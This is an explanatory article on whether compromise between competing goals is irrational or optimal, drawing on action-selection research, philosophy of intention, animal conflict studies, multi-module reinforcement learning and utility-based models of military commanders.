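# Compromise between competing goals: irrationality or optimal choice

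## What it means to compromise between goals

An agent with more than one goal compromises when it takes an action that is not the best available for any single goal. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied such compromises and disagree about whether they are rational.

A walker in an open field wants to reach either of two targets, each 100 metres away, in directions 60 degrees apart. She heads midway between them. Judged one step at a time, this heading has some merit. Her first metre brings her about 0.87 metres closer to both targets, whereas a metre straight towards one would bring her a full metre closer to it but only half a metre closer to the other. But the whole journey is wasteful, because if she turns only when she reaches the midpoint between the targets, she walks about 137 metres to reach one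 that was 100 metres away.

Whether she has made a mistake depends on facts not given here. If both targets are sure to stay where they are, and she does not care which she reaches, she gains nothing by walking the extra 37 metres. If one of them may vanish while she walks, or if she may learn on the way that she prefers one, staying close to both could be worth the detour.

The dispute is about actions that are best for none of the agent's goals, but in ordinary use the word "compromise" covers much more. In *Intra-Personal Compromises*, Raikka (2024) quotes Wendt's remark that every trade-off between values can count as a compromise. In that broad sense, a shopper who buys the cheapest coat has compromised between warmth and thrift, even though that coat is the best available for thrift.

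### Goals, utility and dominated options

A goal, such as being at the left-hand target, is a state of affairs that the agent values to some degree and that the agent's actions tend to bring about or prevent. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe having a goal as having a mental state that directs behaviour towards what is likely to achieve the goal and away from what is not. They add that goals combine. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can form the joint goal of running it uninjured, and will then still train but lengthen the practice runs gradually.

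A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much the agent prefers them. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to nothing, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 0. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Frederick Crabbe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Academy, used expected utility to study moving agents in a paper in the workshop proceedings *Modeling Natural Action Selection*, edited by Bryson, Prescott and Seth (2005). In one setting, a target is worth 100 to the agent and has a 0.995 chance of surviving each time step. If the target is 40 steps away, the chance that it is still there when the agent arrives is 0.995^40, or about 0.82, so the expected utility of going straight to it is about 82.

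Two more terms are easiest to see with numbers side by side. Suppose an animal can visit only one of four sites, which offer these amounts of food and water:

| Site | Food | Water | Total with weights 1 and 1 | Total with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| South | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| East | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| West | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

An option is dominated if another available option is better on at least one goal and no worse on any other. West is dominated because East has more of both food and water. A weighted sum is a utility function that multiplies each goal's score by a fixed weight and adds the results, as in the last two columns. The weights set a rate of exchange, which is how much of one goal the agent would give up for a given gain on another. With weights of 3 for food and 1 for water, the animal would give up to three units of water for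 one more unit of food.

### Tyrrell's definition

Much of the technical discussion of compromise comes from research on action selection, which *Introduction. Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) defines as the task of resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives. Later researchers took up the definition of compromise in Toby Tyrrell's University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993). Tyrrell built a simulated world in which an animal had to find food and water, avoid predators and hazards, keep itself clean and reproduce. He then compared several mechanisms for deciding what the animal should do next.

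He defined a compromise candidate as an action that might benefit two or more of the animal's systems "to an intermediate degree", where a system is the part of the mechanism devoted to one need. He wrote that such an action may be preferable to the action that most benefits any one system. The ability to choose compromise candidates is the twelfth of his fourteen requirements for a good mechanism. His wording there is stricter, since the action must not be the best choice for any one sub-problem but must be the best when the animal considers all of them at once.

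The two halves of that requirement are separate conditions. In the table, East and West both satisfy the first half, since neither has the most food or the most water. Only East satisfies the second, and only for some weights. If food counts three times as much as water, North is best. The first half can be checked by looking at each goal separately, but the second requires a way to combine the goals, and most of the disagreement is about how to do that. Showing that an action is best for neither of two goals therefore doesn't show that the agent chose badly.

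Tyrrell argued that because the animal's overall problem is to maximise its expected genetic fitness, each system's preference for an action should reflect how much that action adds to fitness. He compared the mechanism he favoured to a prime minister who hears every official explain the pros and cons of each policy for their own department, and then considers them all before deciding. The rival kind of mechanism is like a prime minister who picks the department with the most pressing case and adopts whatever policy suits that department best.

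Even so, Tyrrell thought that adding up the preferences overstated the value of a move that served several needs. Suppose a mate, water and shade all lie to the north-east. Moving that way serves three needs but is worth less than the sum of their separate values, because by the time the animal has mated and drunk, some urgent demand will probably have interrupted it, or it may have cooled down without shade. His rule therefore struck a balance between the sum of the preferences and the largest single one.

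### Blends and middle options

The walker's heading and the East site are two kinds of compromise action. The walker's heading is a blend, an action that lies between the actions best for each goal, which here are the headings to the two targets. The East site is a middle option, a separate alternative that serves each goal to an intermediate degree. East could be in the opposite direction from both North and South and still offer six units of each resource, so a middle option need not lie between the actions best for each goal.

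Crabbe drew this contrast and complained that earlier writers, beginning with Tyrrell, had used the two ideas interchangeably. He thought they did so because their simulated worlds were grids. An animal that can only step from square to square has few moves to choose from, so the difference is hard to see.

In his example of a middle option, an agent needs some of each of two resources. A good source of one is far from a good source of the other, and a third site has poorer supplies of both. The agent should go to the third site whenever that yields more, after subtracting for travel, than visiting both good sources. Suppose each good source is worth 10, the third site supplies 7 of each resource, and each unit of distance travelled subtracts 1. If the third site is 2 units away, going there yields 14 − 2 = 12. If the first good source is 4 units away and the second is 5 units from the first,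 visiting both yields 20 − 9 = 11. The middle option is better in this case, but it would not be if the two good sources were close together.

Some actions also cannot be blended. Humphrys, in *Summary*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis on action selection, notes that averaging actions makes no sense in general and works only for certain types. If two parts of a robot's controller propose different speeds for each wheel, the robot can drive at the average speeds, but eating and sleeping have no average.

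Compromises also differ in how far they satisfy each goal. According to *Unconsciously competing goals can collaborate or compromise* (2014), a commentary in psychology, two goals that are active at once may shape behaviour jointly, so that each is only partly satisfied. This makes sense for food and water, because it is possible to get some of each. But a target is either reached or not, so a walker who stops halfway between two targets has reached neither, and her compromise can help her only through what she does afterwards.

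### Goals to reach and goals to avoid

The kind of goal also matters. An agent meets an approach goal by reaching something and an avoidance goal by staying clear of something. (Crabbe calls these "prescriptive" and "proscriptive" goals.) His example of two approach goals is a female frog or cricket that hears two males calling, either of which may fall silent before she arrives. A cat stalking birds in a flock is in a similar position, since any one of them may fly off.

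An avoidance goal has no final act that completes it. The agent meets it by not doing certain things over time, which usually leaves many actions about equally good. Tyrrell used such a case to argue for compromise. An animal is near a hazard, and there is food to the west. If the animal can attend to only one need at a time and the hazard is more pressing, it runs south, directly away from the hazard. If it can combine its needs, it goes west, which takes it away from the hazard and towards the food.

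The example is persuasive, but it probably doesn't meet his own stricter requirement. If that is the only food available, west is also the best move for food alone, and it is merely acceptable for avoidance. A clearer compromise arises when the hazard lies directly between the animal and its food. Then the straight path is best for food, retreat is best for safety, and a detour around the hazard is best for neither.

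### What "irrational" can mean

People who call a compromise irrational may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One charge is that the agent chose a dominated option. Making this charge requires knowing all of the agent's goals, but not how much each one matters. An animal that goes to West when East is open does worse on both of its goals, however they are weighted. But if the animal also aims to avoid predators, and West is the only site without them, East no longer dominates West.

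Another charge is inconsistency across situations. An animal might pick North over East one day and East over North the next, though its needs haven't changed. Neither option is dominated, but no single set of weights would make both choices strictly best. A single switch could reflect indifference, so a pattern of choices is needed to show inconsistency. Economists test for this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which roughly rules out choices that rank options in a circle. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports a test of this kind on moral judgements, in which most of the people who compromised never violated the axiom.

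The remaining criticism is that the agent fails to settle on anything. Humphrys calls this dithering, meaning that the agent pursues no goal to its end. He expected it from mechanisms that try to satisfy the majority of an agent's goals at every moment. He also saw a drawback in letting one goal take complete control, since the agent then cannot seize an opportunity to serve another. An agent can dither without taking any dominated step, since the walker may be able to justify every metre of her route and still never arrive.

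The ethologist Konrad Lorenz described a goose that wants grain from a human hand but does not quite dare to take it. The muscles that stretch its neck forward and those that pull it back seem to act together, and the neck trembles. Tyrrell cited the goose as evidence that animals keep several tendencies active at once, as his preferred mechanism does. Crabbe read it as two behaviours laid on top of each other, and thought the result was probably one of the least beneficial things the goose could do. The two readings are compatible, because keeping several tendencies active may be a good design for an animal in general and still produce a useless movement in this case.

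### Four positions

Writers on compromise fall roughly into four camps. Some see a compromise action as a failure to choose, and think the agent ought to pick one goal and pursue it. Humphrys comes close to this view in his remarks on averaging and dithering, though the mechanism he thought most balanced lets the other goals correct the leading one when it conflicts with them too much.

Tyrrell holds that compromise is often what an agent maximising a single utility would choose. Kaye and Spurrett (2016) report in *Robots in casinos* that researchers in the cognitive and behavioural sciences commonly assume an agent selects actions efficiently only if it values all its options on one scale. Tyrrell's view fits this assumption.

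Crabbe grants that compromise is permissible but concludes from simulations that it benefits the agent very little. He counts Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* (2000) among the studies whose results seem to contradict the claim that an agent needs to be able to compromise.

The economist Amartya Sen and others accept that preferences can be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked. This supports the view that when two goals have no fixed rate of exchange, an agent can reasonably choose a compromise that no other option beats, even if nothing shows it to be the best.

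## The case that compromise is a failure to choose

The argument that compromise is a failure to choose is strongest when a goal has no value until it is fully achieved. Half a litre of water relieves some thirst, but a student who completes half of a medical degree and half of a law degree can practise neither profession. Similarly, the walker gains nothing until she reaches one of her targets.

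With a convex score, each step towards the goal adds more than the one before. A score of this kind is an extreme case, because only the last step adds anything.

*Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* describes an experiment with two goals. Participants had 15 trials in which to collect two kinds of points, and each goal counted only if its points passed a threshold. To simplify, suppose each trial guarantees one point toward either goal, and each goal requires ten. A participant who keeps the two totals level ends with 8 and 7 and meets neither goal, while one who completes the first goal before starting the second ends with 10 and 5 and meets one. If each goal required only seven points, both participants would meet both goals. So when points are guaranteed, pursuing one goal at a time never does worse than keeping the totals level.

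The actual task was more complicated, because the offers varied and participants had to decide whether to accept each one or wait. According to the paper, keeping the totals level in this task makes a participant more likely to meet both goals, at the risk of failing. Securing one goal first may make her more likely to meet at least one. The better plan therefore depends on how much more she values meeting both goals than meeting just one.

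### Buridan's ass and the need to settle

The best-known story about an agent that fails to choose is Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. In the version told in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty cannot decide whether to eat or drink, and dies.

Standing still fits the definition of a compromise action, since it is best for neither the donkey's hunger nor its thirst. It is also dominated by eating, which does more for hunger and no less for thirst, because standing still doesn't get the donkey any water either.

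An agent that maximised expected utility would not starve. It would rank eating first and drinking first as equally good, and both far above dying, so it could toss a coin. The deadlock arises only for an agent that won't act until it has a stronger reason for one option than for the other. The story therefore supports a fairly modest conclusion, that an agent must sometimes pick one option without a reason to prefer it to the other.

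The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a more general account of why agents need to settle what to do. In his view, an intention differs from a desire because it settles the question. Someone can want to spend Saturday with her sister in the north and also with a friend in the south, but she cannot sensibly intend both if she knows she has time for only one. Once she intends to go north, she stops weighing the two visits unless something new comes up, and she can buy a ticket and tell her sister when to expect her. People have limited time to deliberate, and their later plans depend on their earlier ones, so an agent who constantly reconsidered every decision would get little done.

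On Bratman's view, a compromise can have a drawback that the distance walked doesn't measure. A walker who heads midway between two targets hasn't decided which one she is going to, and until she does, she can't make any plan that depends on that decision. But the view doesn't require her to decide at once, since she loses little by waiting if her later plans don't depend on the decision yet.

### Animals between approach and avoidance

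Psychologists have studied similar deadlocks in people and animals. In the 1930s Kurt Lewin sorted conflicts by whether the options attract or repel. He expected a conflict between two attractive options to be short, because a small step towards one strengthens its pull and weakens the pull of the other. When both options are unpleasant, a step towards one strengthens the push back, so the person stays in the middle or tries to leave the situation.

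Neal Miller worked out what happens when one place both attracts and repels an animal. He assumed that both tendencies grow stronger as the animal gets closer, and that avoidance grows faster than approach. Suppose, for example, that at a distance of d metres from some food the pull towards it is 10 − 0.5d and the push away from it is 14 − 1.5d. At 8 metres the pull is 6 and the push is 2, so the animal advances. At 2 metres the pull is 9 and the push is 11, so it retreats. The two are equal at 4 metres, so it stops there. Rats that had both fed and received electric shocks at the end of an alley behaved much like this, typically running part of the way to the food and then halting.

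A rat that stops partway to food avoids the shock but doesn't eat, which is no better than never setting out. If nothing changes while it waits, it has wasted the effort of getting there. Critics of compromise have this pattern in mind, although stopping partway would be easier to justify if the danger sometimes went away.

In Lorenz's trembling goose, the same conflict appears in the muscles instead of the animal's position. Crabbe's mechanical explanation, in the proceedings that Bryson and colleagues edited, is that feeding and recoiling do not share a "common final path", so neither has to give way and the goose does both at once. He suggested that the same is true of dogs that display fear and anger together. If he is right, the goose has not weighed a compromise against the alternatives. Its trembling also neither gets it the grain nor moves it out of reach.

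Crabbe admitted that this was speculative, but added that it might not be much more so than the usual reading, in which the animal deliberately considers compromise candidates. Either way, the goose's behaviour is better evidence about how behaviours mix in a nervous system than about what a goose with two goals ought to do.

### Averaging "pass left" and "pass right"

Averaging motor commands can produce an even clearer failure. Suppose a wheeled robot is driving straight at a post. One control module outputs a command to steer 30 degrees left, another outputs a command to steer 30 degrees right, and the controller averages the two. The average is zero degrees, so the robot drives into the post.

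Either proposal would have worked without the other. The safe headings form two ranges, one on each side of the post, and the average of a heading from each range can fall in the gap between them. Averaging is safe only when every heading between the proposals is also safe. If the modules had proposed clear headings of 20 and 40 degrees to the left, the average of 30 degrees would have been clear too.

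Humphrys's caution about actions that have no sensible average doesn't cover this case, because headings can be averaged. Here, the average is the one heading the robot should avoid.

The case is an odd argument against compromising between goals, though, because both proposals serve the same goal of getting past the post. The robot has failed to choose between two means, and it would crash even if it had no other goal.

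An engineer can make averaging less dangerous by weighting the proposals unequally. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller with four modules (stabilise, avoid, approach and explore), each of which proposes a motor action. Another component assigns each module a priority, converts the priorities into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the proposals. Training penalises evenly spread weights, which encourages the controller to rely on few modules at a time. If the robot at the post gave its two proposals weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it would steer 24 degrees to the left, which might be enough to miss the post. But a controller that relies this heavily on one module has more or less chosen it, which supports much of the critics' case.

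### Adding up the value of each goal

The other remedy is to combine scores instead of actions. Each module scores every available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest total. At the post, both modules would give "straight ahead" a very low score, so the robot would go left or right.

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars studied this design in 2003 under the name Q-decomposition. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Each module has its own reward and learns its own Q-values, which are the values of taking each action in each situation. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the largest sum.

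The design is appealing because it breaks a very large problem into small ones. Laroche and colleagues used the game Pac-Boy, in which a player moves through a maze with 76 positions, collects fruit and avoids two ghosts. Since fruit may or may not be present at 75 positions, the game has about 10^28 possible states. A module for one piece of fruit needs to represent only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, 152 combinations in all.

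Splitting the problem up also makes the values easier to learn. In a smaller test on a 5-by-5 grid with five pieces of fruit, the same researchers trained neural networks on the correct values for 1,000 situations. Networks trained on the separate values of the pieces of fruit learned more easily from so few examples than a network trained on the overall value of the best route, even though the overall value is the better target in theory.

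The danger comes from the assumption each module uses about later moves, which it needs because the value of a move now depends on what the agent does next. In the most common version, which Laroche and colleagues call egocentric planning, each module computes its values as if its own goal will control every later move. But the agent can follow only one sequence of moves, so when the goals require different moves, the modules' assumptions cannot all be true and the sum of their values is too high.

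### Three rewards on three arms

Suppose an agent starts at the centre of three arms, with a reward worth 1 at the end of each arm, 5 steps away. On each turn, the agent can take a step or wait. It discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward it will reach after k steps is worth 0.9^k now.

If the agent waits for one turn, it could then reach any of the rewards on the sixth turn, and the three values add up to 3 × 0.9^6 = 1.594. If it steps into one arm instead, it could reach that arm's reward on the fifth turn but either of the others only on the seventh, because it would have to step back first. Those values add up to 0.9^5 + 2 × 0.9^7 = 1.547. Waiting has the higher total, so the agent waits. The calculation is the same on each following turn, so it keeps waiting and earns 0. Visiting the three rewards one after another would earn 0.9^5 + 0.9^15 + 0.9^25, or about 0.87.

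No route could earn 1.594, because that total includes three journeys that leave the centre at the same time, and the agent can make only one of them.

A random push out of the centre would not help much either. The table gives the sum for each move when the agent is partway along an arm.

| Steps from the nearest reward | Step towards it | Wait | Step back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the centre) | 1.547 | 1.594 | – | Wait |
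| 4 | 1.517 | 1.547 | 1.594 | Step back |
| 3 | 1.504 | 1.517 | 1.547 | Step back |
| 2 | 1.507 | 1.504 | 1.517 | Step back |
| 1 | 1.528 | 1.507 | 1.504 | Take the reward |

An agent that starts 2, 3 or 4 steps from a reward walks back to the centre and stays there. Only an agent that starts next to a reward takes it.

The length of the arms does not affect the choice at the centre. If g is the discount, dividing both sums by g^5 makes waiting worth 3g and moving worth 1 + 2g². Waiting is worth more when 2g² − 3g + 1 is negative. This expression equals (2g − 1)(g − 1), so it is negative for every discount between 0.5 and 1. Laroche and colleagues found the same threshold of 0.5 in a grid with three pieces of fruit, where an agent following the summed values repeatedly moved into a wall. Adding arms widens the range of discounts that trap the agent, and with four arms the range starts at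 one third.

The problem does not arise with only two arms, because moving is then always better than waiting. Moving is worth 1 + g² and waiting is worth 2g, so moving is worth (1 − g)² more. This agrees with Lewin's expectation that an agent between two attractive things soon moves towards one of them.

However, two rewards are enough to trap the agent if taking one ends the run. The agent walks along an arm until it is one step from the reward. Taking the reward scores 0.9, while waiting beside it scores 0.9^2 + 0.9^10, or about 1.16, because the other reward still counts towards the total. The agent therefore waits there indefinitely.

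### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state like the centre an attractor. A state is an attractor if the highest value of any single action, summed across modules, is smaller than the total value of each module's own best action, discounted by one step. They prove that if an agent using egocentric planning can stay in a state, it does so exactly when the state is an attractor.

Even an agent that can't stand still may wander around a group of similar states and never reach a goal, which Humphrys called dithering.

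They see a resemblance to Buridan's ass but also an important difference. The donkey's two options are equally good, so a coin toss would save it. For the agent at the centre of the three arms, waiting has a strictly higher total than moving, so there is no tie to break, and the agent mistakenly prefers to wait.

They also identify problems where the trap cannot occur. If no action ever sets any goal back by more than one lost turn, there are no attractors. Some scheduling problems satisfy this condition, because work on one task delays the others without undoing them. Navigation problems usually don't, since a step towards one place is often a step away from another.

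The trap appeared in Pac-Boy as well. Each fruit position had a 50 per cent chance of holding fruit at the start of a game. The player gained 1 point for each piece of fruit and lost 10 for touching a ghost, and the game ended when all the fruit was gone or after 300 steps. With egocentric planning and a discount of 0.9, the player went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It then dodged the ghost perfectly, but it left most of the fruit uneaten.

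Lowering the discount to 0.4 made the same program play almost optimally. At that discount, distant fruit hardly counts, so the player mostly goes for whatever is nearest, which is close to what the critics of compromise would advise. But a piece of fruit 5 steps away is then worth only 0.4^5, or about 0.01, and when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the program could no longer reliably detect distant fruit.

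### Bad ways of combining goals

A defender of compromise can accept all these cases and reply that the fault lies in particular ways of combining goals. This is easiest to check in the three-arm example, where we can keep the sum and change only the assumption about later moves. Suppose every module computes its value for the same plan of visiting the three rewards one after another. The separate values are then 0.590, 0.206 and 0.072, and their sum is 0.868, exactly what the agent will earn. If the agent waits one turn first, the sum falls to 0.9 × 0.868 = 0.781. Moving now has the higher total, so the agent is no longer trapped.

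*VaDar* (2026) contains a short proof that adding the separate values gives the same result as adding the rewards first and computing a single value. The proof assumes that the weights are fixed and that all the values are exact and refer to the same policy, which is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. It doesn't cover weights that change with the situation or values that are approximate, and practical systems often have both.

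However, modules can agree about the policy and still produce bad behaviour. Laroche and colleagues also examined modules that all assume later moves will be random. These produce no attractors, but they make the agent too cautious. For example, it would not cross a bridge, because a random walker would probably fall off.

In their own proposal, empathic planning, each module computes its values for the policy that the whole agent is following. They prove that this leads to the best overall policy if every module has access to the full state of the world. In Pac-Boy, the modules had only partial information, so the proof doesn't apply, but the method still came close to optimal play, although it had trouble collecting the last pieces of fruit. It was also far more robust to noisy rewards than egocentric planning was.

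More recent work still adds up goal values in this way. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) train a program to reach distant goals by rewarding it for reaching intermediate ones. They estimate the value of each intermediate goal separately, under the policy the program is actually following, and add the estimates. Their method had the best average performance of those they compared across five simulated tasks. But the intermediate goals lie along a planned path to one final goal, so they conflict much less than rewards at the ends of separate arms. The result is therefore only weak evidence about agents with conflicting goals.

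The critics still have a practical objection. Computing each module's values for the whole agent's policy requires predicting what the agent will do, which depends on all the other goals. This brings back some of the complexity that dividing the problem was meant to remove. An agent that lacks the computing power for this may do better to choose the nearest reward and pursue it until it gets there than to follow a misleading sum. In the three-arm example, that simple rule earns the full 0.87.

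Even so, the rule is useful there because there is nothing to gain at the centre. But an animal that goes to the East site gets both food and water, and none of these failures is a reason for it to go elsewhere. They are also not a reason to avoid a detour around a hazard, since the detour still gets the animal to its food. The robot's crash is not a reason to avoid the detour either, because the detour passes the hazard on one side and the robot did not.

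Bratman himself described a case in which he thought it reasonable to pursue two goals that cannot both be achieved. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to guide a missile to a target in each. The games are linked so that she can't hit both targets, and she knows this. Each target is hard to hit, so she may have a better chance of hitting one if she tries for both. In his view, she does not intend to hit either target in particular, since intending to hit both would conflict with what she knows, but she can still aim at each until one missile hits.

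## The case that compromise maximises a single utility

Bratman's player splits her effort because she thinks this gives her the best chance of hitting a target. Defenders of compromise apply the same reasoning to any agent with several goals. The agent can rank its actions by how well each one serves all the goals together, and the top-ranked action may not be the best one for any single goal. An agent that takes this action compromises, but it still makes a definite choice.

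### One utility function for several goals

The simplest way to build such a ranking is a weighted sum. An agent that ranks its actions this way has one utility function but still has several goals.

Adding the scores makes sense only if the goals are independent, meaning that progress on one is worth the same however the other is going. This requires two gambles to have the same expected utility. In the first, a coin toss decides whether the agent achieves both goals or neither. In the second, the toss decides which one it achieves. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the first gamble has an expected utility of half of 1, and the second has half of 0.6 plus half of 0.4. Both equal 0.5, and they would be equal for any other weights.

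Many people would not be indifferent between such gambles. Someone who wants a left shoe and a right shoe would take the first, because one shoe is useless. Someone who has asked two friends for a lift home would take the second, which guarantees her exactly one lift. Neither has a utility function that adds up the two goals.

### Why the shape of the scores matters

Suppose a man is choosing where to live along a straight road. His workplace is at one end, A, and his mother's house is at the other end, B. He wants to live near both. Let d be the position of his home, with d = 0 at A and d = 1 at B.

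If short trips hardly bother him but long ones exhaust him, his scores are concave, such as 1 − d² for being near work and 1 − (1 − d)² for being near his mother. Moving the first tenth of the way from A to B lowers the first score by only 0.01, while moving the last tenth lowers it by 0.19. With equal weights, he should live at the midpoint, where both scores are 0.75 and the total is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 at either end.

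If he cares more about one goal, he should live somewhat closer to it. With a weight of w on A and 1 − w on B, a small move towards B gains him 2(1 − w)(1 − d) on B and loses him 2wd on A, per unit of distance. The gain and loss are equal when d = 1 − w, so a weight of 0.6 on A puts his best position 0.4 from A. Small changes in the weights move this position only slightly.

Now suppose he mainly wants to be within walking distance, and that once he has to drive, a few more kilometres make little difference. His scores are then convex, for example (1 − d)² and d². With equal weights, the total is 0.5 at either end but only 0.25 at the midpoint, which is the worst place on the road. Giving one end even slightly more weight makes that end the best place to live, and no weights make anywhere in between the best.

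With linear scores of 1 − d and d, every kilometre changes each score by the same amount. If the weights are also equal, every point on the road has the same total, so he has no reason to prefer the middle or to avoid it. The table shows the totals for the three cases.

| Position d | Concave, equal weights | Concave, 0.6 on A | Linear, equal weights | Convex, equal weights | Convex, 0.6 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
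| 0 (A) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1 (B) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

One formula covers all three. The weighted total at position d is

w(1 − d) + (1 − w)d + c × d(1 − d)

where c is 1 for the concave scores, 0 for the linear ones and −1 for the convex ones. The first two terms make a straight line, which slopes towards whichever goal has more weight. The last term is zero at both ends and largest in size at the midpoint, so it acts as a bonus for being in the middle when c is positive and as a penalty when c is negative.

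The formula also shows that concave scores do not always favour a compromise. If c is 0.2, the bonus is small, and the man should live between the ends only if the weight on A is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, the slope of the line outweighs the bonus and he should live at one end.

With convex scores, he could do better by alternating. If he slept at A half the time and at B the other half, each goal's score would average 0.5, twice its score at the midpoint. An agent can therefore divide its time fairly between two goals and still have good reason never to choose the middle.

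The argument so far assumes that the scores are added. When each goal has little value without the other, like one shoe of a pair, multiplying the scores may be more appropriate. The product of the two convex scores is 0 at each end of the road and 0.0625 at the midpoint, so the midpoint becomes the best place, although it had the lowest equally weighted sum.

A defender of this view does not have to defend every compromise and can agree with the critics about the walker whose two targets are certain to stay where they are.

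### Commanders with two objectives

Smith and Dodd (2011), in *Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives*, applied an additive utility to British military commanders. A commander in the field has a tactical objective, an immediate military aim, and a strategic objective, which concerns the wider campaign and encourages restraint and public trust. He chooses how intensely to engage the enemy. Higher intensity generally makes him more likely to achieve the tactical objective but less likely to achieve the strategic one.

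Let P₁(d) be the share of the possible tactical gain that he expects at intensity d, and P₂(d) the share of the possible strategic damage. Both rise from 0 to 1 as the intensity increases. Smith and Dodd show that he maximises his expected utility by maximising

V(d) = r × P₁(d) − P₂(d)

The number r is the most he could gain tactically divided by the most he could lose strategically, with each multiplied by its weight. They call the logarithm of r his "daring". For example, suppose r is 1.5 and a moderate intensity would secure 80 per cent of the gain at the cost of 30 per cent of the damage. That intensity is worth 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.9. Holding back completely is worth 0 and all-out combat is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the moderate intensity is better than both.

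Smith and Dodd assume that each curve is S-shaped, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. P₁ is steepest at what they call the mission point, the intensity at which a little more force adds most to tactical success. P₂ is steepest at what they call the campaign point, where a little more force does the most additional damage to the campaign. In statistical terms, these points are the modes of the two curves.

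The order of the two points matters because an S-shaped curve is convex before its steepest point and concave after it. If the mission point comes first, each increase in intensity between the two points adds less gain and more damage than the one before. V can therefore have only one peak in that range, as it does with concave scores. A commander whose daring puts the peak there has a sensible compromise available, and a slight change in his daring moves the peak only slightly.

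If the campaign point comes first, each increase in intensity between the two points adds more gain and less damage than the one before. An intensity at which gain and damage balance is then a low point, like the middle of the road with convex scores. One good choice lies below it, close to restraint, and the other lies above it, close to full combat. As the commander's daring rises, his best choice eventually jumps from the lower intensity to the higher one.

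The jump can be dangerous when several commanders work side by side. Two commanders with the same information, similar training and almost the same daring may act differently, one committing to an offensive while the other retreats. Each has maximised his own expected utility, but together they may produce a disaster. Headquarters therefore has a reason to prefer missions in which compromise is the best choice, since neighbouring commanders will then tend to act alike.

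The commander doesn't need to compromise if he can secure the whole tactical gain at an intensity that does no strategic damage, since that intensity is best for both objectives. No compromise can beat both holding back and all-out combat if, at every intensity, the share of the damage he does is at least as large as the share of the gain he secures. The value of any intensity is then at most (r − 1) × P₁(d). If r is 1 or less, this is no better than the 0 he gets by holding back, and if r is more than 1, it is no better than the r − 1 he gets from all-out combat.

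### Dividing time between two tasks

In Smith and Dodd's worked example, a battle group has to evacuate vulnerable civilians from two districts of a city and then secure two other districts. Each task has a known minimum duration, but delays may add to it, and the commander must decide in advance how to divide the 2 units of time available for delays between the two tasks. He counts a task as a failure unless the group finishes both of its districts.

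The commander doesn't know how long the delays will be, so his chance of finishing a task increases gradually with the time he allows for it. His expected utility therefore changes smoothly with that time, which weakens the apparent case for pursuing one all-or-nothing goal at a time.

In the simplest version of the example, where the parameter α equals 1, the chance of finishing one district within a delay of t is t/(t + λ). A larger λ makes long delays more likely. The chance of finishing both districts of a task, one after the other, is the square of this, (t/(t + λ))². If λ is 1 and he allows one unit of time, he has a 1 in 2 chance of finishing one district and a 1 in 4 chance of finishing both.

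If λ is the same for both tasks and he cares equally about them, he should maximise the expected number of tasks completed. The table compares three ways to divide the 2 units.

| λ | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.813 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
| 1.6 | 0.296 | 0.291 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.224 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.111 |

He should divide the time evenly when delays tend to be short, but give it all to one task when they tend to be long, because half the time would then probably not be enough for either.

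The change from one regime to the other happens in two stages. The slope of the chance curve is 2λt/(t + λ)³, which is greatest at t = λ/2. An even split gives each task 1 unit. If λ is less than 2, this is past the steepest point, so moving a little time from one task to the other loses more than it gains, and the even split is a local maximum (better than any nearby split). If λ is more than 2, the opposite is true, and the even split is a local minimum.

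But a local maximum can be worse than a more distant alternative. The even split yields 2/(1 + λ)² tasks, and giving all the time to one yields 4/(2 + λ)². The even split yields more only if λ is below √2 (about 1.41). Between √2 and 2, it is better than its neighbours but worse than either extreme, as the row for 1.6 shows. In that range, a commander who started with an even split and tested only small adjustments would miss the better plan.

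Smith and Dodd's 2011 preprint gives the condition for a local minimum the wrong way round, apparently because of a sign error. But their conclusion in words agrees with the calculation here. They advise headquarters to give a commander enough time to expect to finish both parts of the mission.

Even with enough time, the best split can still jump. Suppose λ is 1 and the commander comes to care more about securing districts than about evacuating civilians. At first he should gradually increase the time for securing from 1 unit to about 1.32. Once securing matters about 1.36 times as much as evacuating, he should suddenly give it all 2 units. This happens even though the two steepest points are in the order that favours compromise, since they come at half a unit of time for each task and both fit within the 2 units available. That order guarantees a local peak at a compromise, but giving all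 the time to one task can still produce more utility.

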